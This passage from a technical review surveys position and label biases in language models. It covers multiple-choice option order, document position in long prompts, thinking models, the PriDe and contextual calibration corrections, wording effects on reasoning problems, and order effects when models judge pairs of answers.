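| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Most gaps are larger than in English, and some are far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-5.2's gap is 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English. Qwen3-32B's gap is 29.5 points in Arabic but below 4 in the other four languages.

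These outliers follow no obvious rule. The amount of training text in each language would not explain why GPT-5.2 does so much worse in Chinese than in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below 4 points throughout. A model with a small gap in English may therefore have a large gap in another language, even a widely used one like Chinese.

### Documents in long prompts

For their document test, Li and colleagues put 20 documents into each prompt and moved the one containing the answer through five positions, as Liu and colleagues had done. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The gaps between positions were much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap.

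| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Six of the eight English gaps lie between 2.1 and 2.8 points. With 500 questions and 10% of the answers changing from one position to another, as in the earlier calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points over five positions. The English results are therefore compatible with no systematic preference in the larger models, although Li and colleagues see a shallow U in most of their curves. The gaps of about 6 points for both DeepSeek models in Arabic are harder to attribute to chance.

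The comparison with the 2023 results is not quite fair, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset. A passage on an unrelated subject is easier to dismiss than one that a search system has ranked as relevant. But the 2023 models still showed the position effect with random distractors, so some of the improvement is probably due to the newer models.

Twenty passages also fill only a small part of a modern context window, the longest prompt that a model accepts. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the window the prompt filled, from 6% to 100%. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and placed a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant material.

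Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle when the prompt filled up to half of the context window. As prompts grew longer, the beginning lost its advantage until accuracy there was no higher than in the middle, while the end kept its advantage. Veseli and colleagues use this shift to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Those who found a U-shaped pattern had mostly used prompts of up to 6,000 tokens, while those who found none had used prompts of up to about 100,000.

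They also asked two questions about each text, one that the text answers directly and one that requires an inference. For example, after reading that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, a model had to say whether Julie is younger than Julian and whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When the model got the stated fact right, the position of the text made little difference to whether it got the inference right. The bias therefore arises mainly in finding the information, much less in reasoning with it.

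Two other tests fit the pattern of models doing worse with information at the start of very long prompts. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with recent text, and that in long prompts they often did better with the middle than the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed the relevant code at different points in 128,000 tokens of source code, enough to fill the context window of Llama-3.1-405B. When the relevant code was at the start, that model's accuracy dropped to 40% in COBOL, an old business programming language, but stayed around 60% in Java.

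More recent models differ too much for a single curve to describe them. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) condensed novels by Balzac to various lengths and inserted invented facts at different depths, from near the beginning to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash found nearly all the facts at every depth in prompts of up to a million tokens, as did DeepSeek-V3.2 in prompts of up to 128,000. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a pronounced U-shaped curve, and when the facts were in the middle, it correctly answered only about half of the questions that required an inference.

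Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through prompts of the maximum length. GPT-5-mini found all ten when most lay near the two ends, and none when they clustered around the middle. They calculate a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that such a difference would arise by chance. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they come from a single prompt, so one failure, such as a refusal to answer, could have spoiled all ten.

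A bias found in such tests may have little effect on a working search system. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found that position bias is marginal in practical retrieval-augmented generation. A real search puts both useful and misleading passages in the favoured positions, so the benefit and the harm largely cancel out.

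### Thinking models

Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested this on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with thinking mode switched on. V3.2's accuracy became more even across positions in both tasks. V4 had little room to improve on multiple choice because its accuracy gaps between positions were only 1.5 to 3.4 points without thinking. Its overall accuracy on that task fell slightly with thinking on.

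The researchers examined 65 questions from the document test on which V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, it had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and missed the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the difference in the other 22.

These results are weak evidence about thinking models in general. Both models come from one developer, and the document gaps were only 2 to 6 points without thinking. In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer's letter changed whenever its position did, so thinking may have reduced either position bias or label bias.

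Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested a wider range of thinking models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku shuffled the five options of each question once and compared the results with those from the original order.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Questions that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
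| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

Ku concludes that none of the eight models has a position bias. Stable accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a shuffle moves about as many correct answers onto a favoured letter as away from it. Ku also found that no model chose any letter significantly more often than the others, which is better evidence. The instability of the two small models also looks largely random, since they gave the same answer in five identical calls on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

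The small models' results show that a long chain of reasoning is not enough to make answers stable. The test was too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong in one order and 1.3% in the other, so at most 2.5% could have changed between right and wrong. Ku also ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking switched off, but only in the original order, so it is unclear how much thinking contributed to their stability.

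*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran a smaller test, giving three models about 100 medical questions per condition with a cue that favoured option B. GPT-5 scored 92% when the cue pointed to the correct answer and 94% when it pointed to a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86% and 90%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% and 97%. The paper calls accuracy broadly stable, but Gemini's two confidence intervals do not overlap, which is hard to reconcile with immunity to the cue. A pull towards B would have made Gemini more accurate when B was correct, so it may have avoided the cued position.

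Order can matter more when the questions are harder. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The typical design was about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text. The study gave thinking models all 1,858 pairs in both orders and asked them to choose the sounder design.

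GPT-5.2 was right in only one of the two orders on 21% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V4 on 24%, although Li and colleagues had found small gaps for both models in English. The figure was 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark excludes pairs that several models had solved in both orders, which somewhat exaggerates this disagreement. Its makers estimate that about 14% of the pairs are invalid, for instance because the change did not make the design clearly worse.

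Chance accounts for an unknown part of these figures, because each model saw each order only once. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time. A judge with no position bias and a 66% chance of being right on every call would be right in only one of the two orders on 45% of the pairs.

The direction of the disagreements is the better evidence of position bias. When a model was right in only one of the two orders, the sound design was usually first. Even on pairs they solved in both orders, the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 tended to think for longer when the sound design came second, and several models were less confident. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

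These results fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion that order matters when a model is unsure, and the finding by Ok and colleagues that flips become rarer as accuracy rises. Thinking models appear unaffected by order on MMLU and the law school test because they can answer nearly all the questions, but their answers are much less stable on questions they can't answer.

More thinking may still help on hard questions by making the correct answer easier to find. Ebadian and colleagues varied reasoning effort on 1,000 pairs, and every model they tested this way solved more pairs in both orders as it used more tokens, with diminishing returns. They do not report how much of the gain came from fewer flips and how much from fewer stable errors. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the thinking budget from zero to 8,192 tokens in four model families and found that no model's bias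 reliably declined with longer thinking. It measured cognitive biases in general, not position bias in particular.

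## Experiments that change labels and words

Moving an answer option usually changes its letter too, so to separate position bias from token bias, researchers change the letters while keeping the options in place, or remove the letters. They have also changed names and phrases in reasoning problems to test whether a model's success depends on familiar wording.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

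Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea of a prior on option letters in a 2023 study that tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, Meta's Llama 30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose "C" most often, at 32.3%.

The researchers then separated the effect of an option's letter from that of its position in two ways. First, they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appeared in every position, so a preference for a position no longer favoured any letter, and an imbalance between letters had to come from the letters themselves. Second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, so any remaining imbalance had to come from position.

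The table shows how these and some milder prompt changes affected GPT-3.5-Turbo. ARC is a set of school science questions, and RStd is the standard deviation of the recalls, in percentage points.

| Prompt | MMLU, RStd | MMLU, accuracy | ARC, RStd | ARC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |
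| Numbers 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Letters in brackets | 8.1 | 66.5% | 4.0 | 82.4% |
| Note that the options are shuffled | 6.1 | 66.3% | 3.9 | 84.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8% | 3.4 | 84.5% |

Shuffling the letters left the imbalance almost unchanged, while removing them reduced it by about four fifths on both tests. Zheng and colleagues therefore judged token bias to be the main cause and position bias a weaker, less regular one.

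The results are less clear for the open models. Without letters, the bias nearly vanished in Llama 13B but stayed pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, it rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because preferences for letters and for positions had partly cancelled out. With no letters to score, the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts for these models, and that change may explain part of the fall in RStd.

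*Look at the Text* (2024) objects that such studies examine only first-token probabilities, and argues that the written answers of instruction-tuned models are more robust. This objection is weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because OpenAI did not expose the model's probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues scored the letter it wrote.

### Changing the order but not the letters

A year later, Wei and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied their letter-only and order-only swaps to six models and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives these flip rates for MMLU and for WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence. "Reshuffle" is the ordinary reversal of the options, which changes both the letter and the position of each option.

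| Model | MMLU, letters only | MMLU, order only | MMLU, reshuffle | WinoGrande, letters only | WinoGrande, order only | WinoGrande, reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 66.4% | 74.5% | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
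| Llama 2 13B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 54.7% | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

The three commercial models at the top were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was PaLM 2 on WinoGrande. The Llama 2 models followed no common pattern.

On WinoGrande, the Llama 2 models come close to the two imaginary models that always choose the first line or always choose "A". All three versions scored between 43% and 49%, no better than guessing between two options. Although they belong to the same family, their biases differed. The 7B version almost always chose the same line, while the 13B version almost always chose the same letter and the third version mostly did.

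The two studies tested slightly different versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and their results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. RStd rises only if the answers lean the same way across many questions, while the flip rate counts every change. Letters may therefore account for most of this model's consistent lean, and order for most of its instability. Some of the flips are probably noise, but Wei and colleagues did not measure how often the answers changed when the same prompt was repeated.

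### Label tests on later models

In *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, GPT-4o had little or no preference for any option. Llama 3.3 leaned towards the second option, and DeepSeek V3 chose the last one less often than the others. The paper calls this token bias, but it could equally be position bias, because the options were labelled in the usual order. Replacing the letters with numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with letters and Llama 3.3 slightly better with numbers.

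*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used legal exam questions to directly test the earlier explanation that the bias is toward particular answer letters. If that were so, changing the letters should change which options the models favor. The paper instead found the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". The test gave the models the answer options without the question, leaving them little to use except existing biases and hints in the wording, so the result may not hold for ordinary exams.

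Removing the letters can strengthen a position bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Without letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position across models. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result is evidence that letters are not the source of every preference.

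A milder remedy is to give every option the same label. Nowak and colleagues tried symbols including a dash and the letter "X", and suspect that "X" introduces its own bias because people use it to mark wrong answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from the literature that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

The evidence for thinking models is indirect, because the tests by Ku and by Li and colleagues changed each answer option's letter and position together. A model that still chooses the same options after a full reshuffle has little of either bias, unless the two cancel out.

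### How PriDe estimates a letter prior

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, which estimates the model's prior probability for each option letter and divides its answer probabilities by that prior. PriDe needs no answer key and no change to the model's weights.

Suppose a question has K options and the tester asks it in all K rotations. In rotation s, letter i labels some option, which we can call o(s, i). The assumption about priors and beliefs from the Canberra example then reads

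P_s(i) = prior(i) × belief(o(s, i)) / Z_s

where Z_s makes the probabilities in rotation s add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over the rotations gives

(1/K) Σ log P_s(i) = log prior(i) + (1/K) Σ log belief(o(s, i)) − (1/K) Σ log Z_s

Over the K rotations, every option appears once at letter i. The middle term on the right is therefore the average log belief over all the options, which is the same for every letter. The last term does not depend on the letter either. So each letter's prior is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it received over the rotations, and rescaling these means to add up to one gives the prior.

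For example, a model might have a prior of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Its beliefs about the capital of Australia are 0.5 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney, and 0.1 each for Melbourne and Perth. The tester sees only the probabilities in the first four rows below.

| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.063 | 0.031 | Canberra |
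| Perth, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.154 | 0.577 | 0.231 | 0.038 | Canberra |
| Melbourne, Perth, Canberra, Sydney | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.150 | Canberra |
| Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Canberra | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.227 | Sydney |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | |
| Estimated prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |

Dividing the fourth row by the prior gives 1.36 for Sydney, 0.45 for Melbourne, 0.45 for Perth and 2.27 for Canberra, which restores the right answer.

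Rotating every question would take four times as many model calls. PriDe rotates only a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, and averages their priors. It then asks each remaining question once and divides the letter probabilities by this average, so the test takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 calls per question. If a new question gives the four letters probabilities of 0.40, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.10, dividing yields 1.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and the answer changes from A to B.

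The shortcut works only to the extent that the prior is the same for every question. If the model had no letter preference on the new question, A was its real choice and the correction has introduced an error. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimates hardly changed between samples of 2% and 20%. A prior from one subject area also reduced the bias in others, though with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two.

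### Estimating the prior from an empty question

An older method, contextual calibration, estimates bias from an input with no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Calibrate Before Use* for GPT-3, which they asked to classify texts after a few worked examples. In one prompt, they put two film reviews, labelled "Negative" and "Positive", before the text "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

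The correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for the empty input. A real review that scores 58% for "Positive" gets a corrected score of 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the prediction changes to "Negative". Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. Accuracy rose by up to 30 points and varied less from prompt to prompt.

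"Calibrate Before Use" traced part of the bias to how common the label words are. On a balanced test with 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often a label appeared on the web correlated (r = 0.67) with how often the model chose it.

Contextual calibration takes less compute than PriDe because it needs only a few extra model calls for each prompt format. But it assumes that a model has the same preference on an empty input as on a real question. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a case where this assumption fails. If the task is to decide whether one text follows from another and both read "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because the texts match. That answer is reasonable for identical texts, so dividing by the model's preference for it adds a bias to the answers on real questions. PriDe avoids this problem by using only real questions.

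### What the corrections leave behind

Ok and colleagues compared several corrections on 41 open models, including small Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The results below are averages over tests with at least three options. The last column gives the share of model pairs whose ranking on a benchmark depends on the order of the options.

| Correction | Position gap | Change in accuracy | Rankings that depend on order |
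|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | 15.4% |
| Dividing by average letter probabilities | 8.2 points | +0.5 points | 15.4% |
| Multiplying probabilities from an order and its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then the order and its reverse | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | 10.6% |

PriDe reduced the position gap by more than 40% but left the flip rate almost unchanged. It stopped some questions from flipping and made nearly as many others flip. It changed which positions the model chose when its answers were unstable, which is also why it did not improve the rankings.

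Multiplying the probabilities from an order and its reverse, a method Wei and colleagues introduced, fails to remove a different kind of bias. Reversing four options moves the one at A to D and the one at B to C, so each option's product includes the model's preferences for both letters. A preference that declines steadily from A to D therefore cancels out, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones does not, because an option at A or D benefits in both orders. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' outputs. PriDe largely removed every pattern they tried.

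A control experiment suggests that the estimated prior is real. Dividing by this prior made the unstable answers about 36% less uneven across the letters. Dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters made them about 34% more uneven and reduced accuracy. Recent open models therefore still have measurable letter preferences, at least when the tester compares next-token probabilities without letting the model reason first.

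Most companies do not expose those probabilities for their hosted models, so *GYROval* describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy for such models. PriDe can be used without the probabilities, but doing so is expensive. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

### Names and cue words in reasoning problems

Jiang and colleagues looked for token bias in the wording of problems. They wrote pairs of problems with the same logic but different words, and gave them to nine models from early 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Most of the problems were versions of the Linda problem, in which the model has to judge which is more likely, a single event or the same event plus a detail. The others were faulty syllogisms, such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly."

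Their statistical test, McNemar's test, ignores the pairs that a model gets right twice or wrong twice. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs with only the original right, and n₂₁ the number with only the changed version right. If the wording makes no difference, errors should fall equally often on either side, and

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

should be close to zero. In one comparison, GPT-4 Turbo had n₁₂ = 110 and n₂₁ = 13, which gives z = −97/√123 = −8.7. Chance would almost never produce a value that far from zero. The net loss was 97 of 500 problems, or 19 points of accuracy.

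The next table summarizes the main comparisons. The third column shows the number of combinations of model and prompting style that had a significant effect after a correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the problem | Pairs | Significant | Example | Only original right | Only changed version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting detail becomes an irrelevant one | 400 | 51 of 54 | GPT-4o | 5 | 360 |
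| Worked example about Linda becomes one about Bob | 500 | 16 of 18 | GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| Celebrity becomes an unknown person | 100 | 19 of 54 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 | 33 |
| "All" and "some" become synonyms | 200 | 23 of 54 | Mistral Large | 48 | 0 |
| Premises cite respected sources | 200 | 36 of 54 | GPT-4o | 63 | 2 |
| Prompt explains the fallacy or names it | 800 | 36 of 36 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 420 |

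The evidence is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that the celebrity test led them to reject every null hypothesis, but about two thirds of its individual comparisons were not significant. Claude 3 Sonnet did better when synonyms replaced "all" and "some". Respected sources such as Bloomberg or MIT lowered accuracy in 16 of the significant comparisons and raised it in 20. All the syllogisms were faulty, so anything that made a model more inclined to answer "no" would have raised its score without improving its reasoning.

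In the best-known result, switching the example from Linda to Bob changes much more than the name. Bob has different interests and a different job, and the correct option comes second in his example but first in Linda's. The recipe for writing the test problems also puts the correct option first in four of the five sets. Unless the researchers shuffled the options afterwards, a model that copied the answer's position from the example would have done better with Linda. Zhao and colleagues had found that GPT-3 often repeated the answer of a single worked example. Part of the apparent effect of the name may therefore be position bias or label bias.

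### From token bias to "not genuine reasoners"

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are "not yet genuine reasoners". They argue that a reasoner reaches the same conclusion however a problem is worded, as long as its logic stays the same. A reasoner may still make mistakes, but they should be random and so equally common in both wordings. The models' mistakes were more common in one wording than in the other, so Jiang and colleagues infer that the models must have relied on surface patterns.

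This shows that wording affected the models' reasoning, which is a weaker conclusion than that they did not reason. A model that solves most problems but is sometimes thrown off by distracting details would fail the same test. Most people would fail it too, since the Linda problem is famous for leading people to choose the wrong option. The standard also gives failures more weight than successes. GPT-4o was almost perfect on both versions of the problems with misleading details when the prompt included three worked examples, but Jiang and colleagues hold that its failures under other prompts are enough to show that it does not reason.

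Some of the changes also altered relevant details. One problem describes Kai, who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker or a law enforcement worker who belongs to cultural preservation organizations. The changed version says that he learns to play the ukulele. The logic is the same, but only the original contains a lure, so the comparison measures how well the lure works, which is the conjunction fallacy itself rather than a bias towards a particular word.

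The improvement with hints is also weak evidence that models don't reason. In everyday conversation, "which is more likely?" can mean "which description suits the person better?" A hint that the problem is about the conjunction fallacy makes it clear that the question is about probability, a clarification that students may need too.

### Disguised paradoxes and current models

Two years later, in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) ran a related test on models from eight companies, each with and without thinking. They note that the latest models no longer make the old mistakes on classic psychological tests. To find out whether the models had just memorized the answers, they rewrote famous probability paradoxes, giving each a different story but keeping its structure.

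The models did well on nearly all the classic versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. The models without thinking, including GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst. Token bias in this sense therefore persists in models newer than those of 2024, and thinking reduces it.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The full set of counterintuitive problems has only 20 exercises, and an unfamiliar story may be harder to follow. On the other hand, stronger models sometimes recognized the original problem despite the new story, which would make the measured drop too small. Avena and colleagues replaced whole stories rather than single words, so their results do not show that changing a name would still cause a current model to make mistakes.

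One of their problems also reverses the correct answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In their version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular sheep that a billionaire has lost. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens a door with the ordinary one.

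If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. It cannot hide the ordinary sheep, because the host has just revealed it. The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so the contestant should stay, with a two in three chance of winning. Several models still gave the classic answer, which is to switch. This mistake is better evidence of reliance on familiar wording than a lower score would be, because recalling the original puzzle would produce the same answer.

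Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. But the same models averaged 96% on 50 ordinary textbook problems, and the best of them, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems. The paper also cites AI's rapid progress in advanced mathematics, including a proof about distances between points in the plane that OpenAI published in May 2026. Evidently, a familiar story can trigger a memorized answer even in a model that can work out the right one.

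## Experiments that swap two answers in front of a model judge

The pairs that a model judge compares, such as two travel blog posts or two summaries of the same article, usually have no answer key, unlike exam questions. Researchers therefore swap the two answers and count how often the verdict flips.

### The first results, from 2023

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score two chatbot answers to each of 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The judges scored each pair in both orders, and the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment.

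| Judge | Answers from | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on either 2 or 66 of the 80 questions, depending only on which answer came first.

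For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 open-ended questions twice, which made the two answers very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the other verdicts favoured the first answer.

Their prompt called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so they reran it with different names. The share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a token bias towards the name "Assistant A". The new names made almost no difference to GPT-4, which still favoured the first answer on 28.7% of the pairs.

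The direction of a judge's bias can change with the prompt. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the second answer in the study by Wang and colleagues and the first in the study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. The prompts differed, since Wang and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues added three worked examples to their prompt, GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the second answer there too. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) found a similar reversal when Llama 2 7B judged which of two summaries was more consistent. The model chose the first summary 17% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 56% with another.

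### When the answers are close in quality

A 2025 study by Shi and colleagues examined position bias systematically across judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists two of the study's measures, consistency and the preference for one position, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) adds a third, the stability of verdicts across identical calls. According to *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the study's main finding is that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Zarei and colleagues cite the study as finding that the bias is stronger when the answers are closer in quality.

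The 2023 results fit this. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, but on only 67.5% when it compared them with Claude-v1's. Consistency was 86% on maths and coding questions, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Despite its high consistency on maths, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 maths comparisons in a separate test with the same prompt.

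Wang and colleagues found that swapping two answers often changed GPT-4's verdict when their scores differed by one point or less, but rarely when they differed by three or more. This is weaker evidence, because the scores came from a model judge rather than from people. If a judge scores two answers one point apart, even a small effect of order can reverse its verdict, whatever the answers' true quality.

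### Newer judges

Small models still often change their verdicts when two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Stronger judges favour one slot less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half, over both orders. On MT-Bench questions, the figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. The study's hypothesis was that three thinking models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. If every verdict names a winner, this measure is half the difference between primacy and recency, so it misses flips in opposite directions that cancel out.

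*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its test is too easy to support that conclusion. Each judge compared two identical answers and could declare a tie. The judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie every time, yet gave inconsistent verdicts on between a third and three quarters of the pairs that were only similar.

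### The summary next to the article

Zarei and colleagues ran a more demanding test in November 2026. Four open-weight models summarized 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, which gave 1,200 pairs per judge. The judges made each comparison with the article above the two summaries and again with it below them.

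The first obstacle was length, as the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner in the original drafts. The researchers set a target of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words, and the model revised its summary until it was within 10% of the target. This reduced the average difference in length from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary then won 57% of the time.

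Position then became the larger problem. When the judges had to name a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

| Judge | Article | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Flip rate | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | +51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | −18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | −6.7 |
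| GPT-4o-mini | below | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | −25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −31.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | +13.3 |
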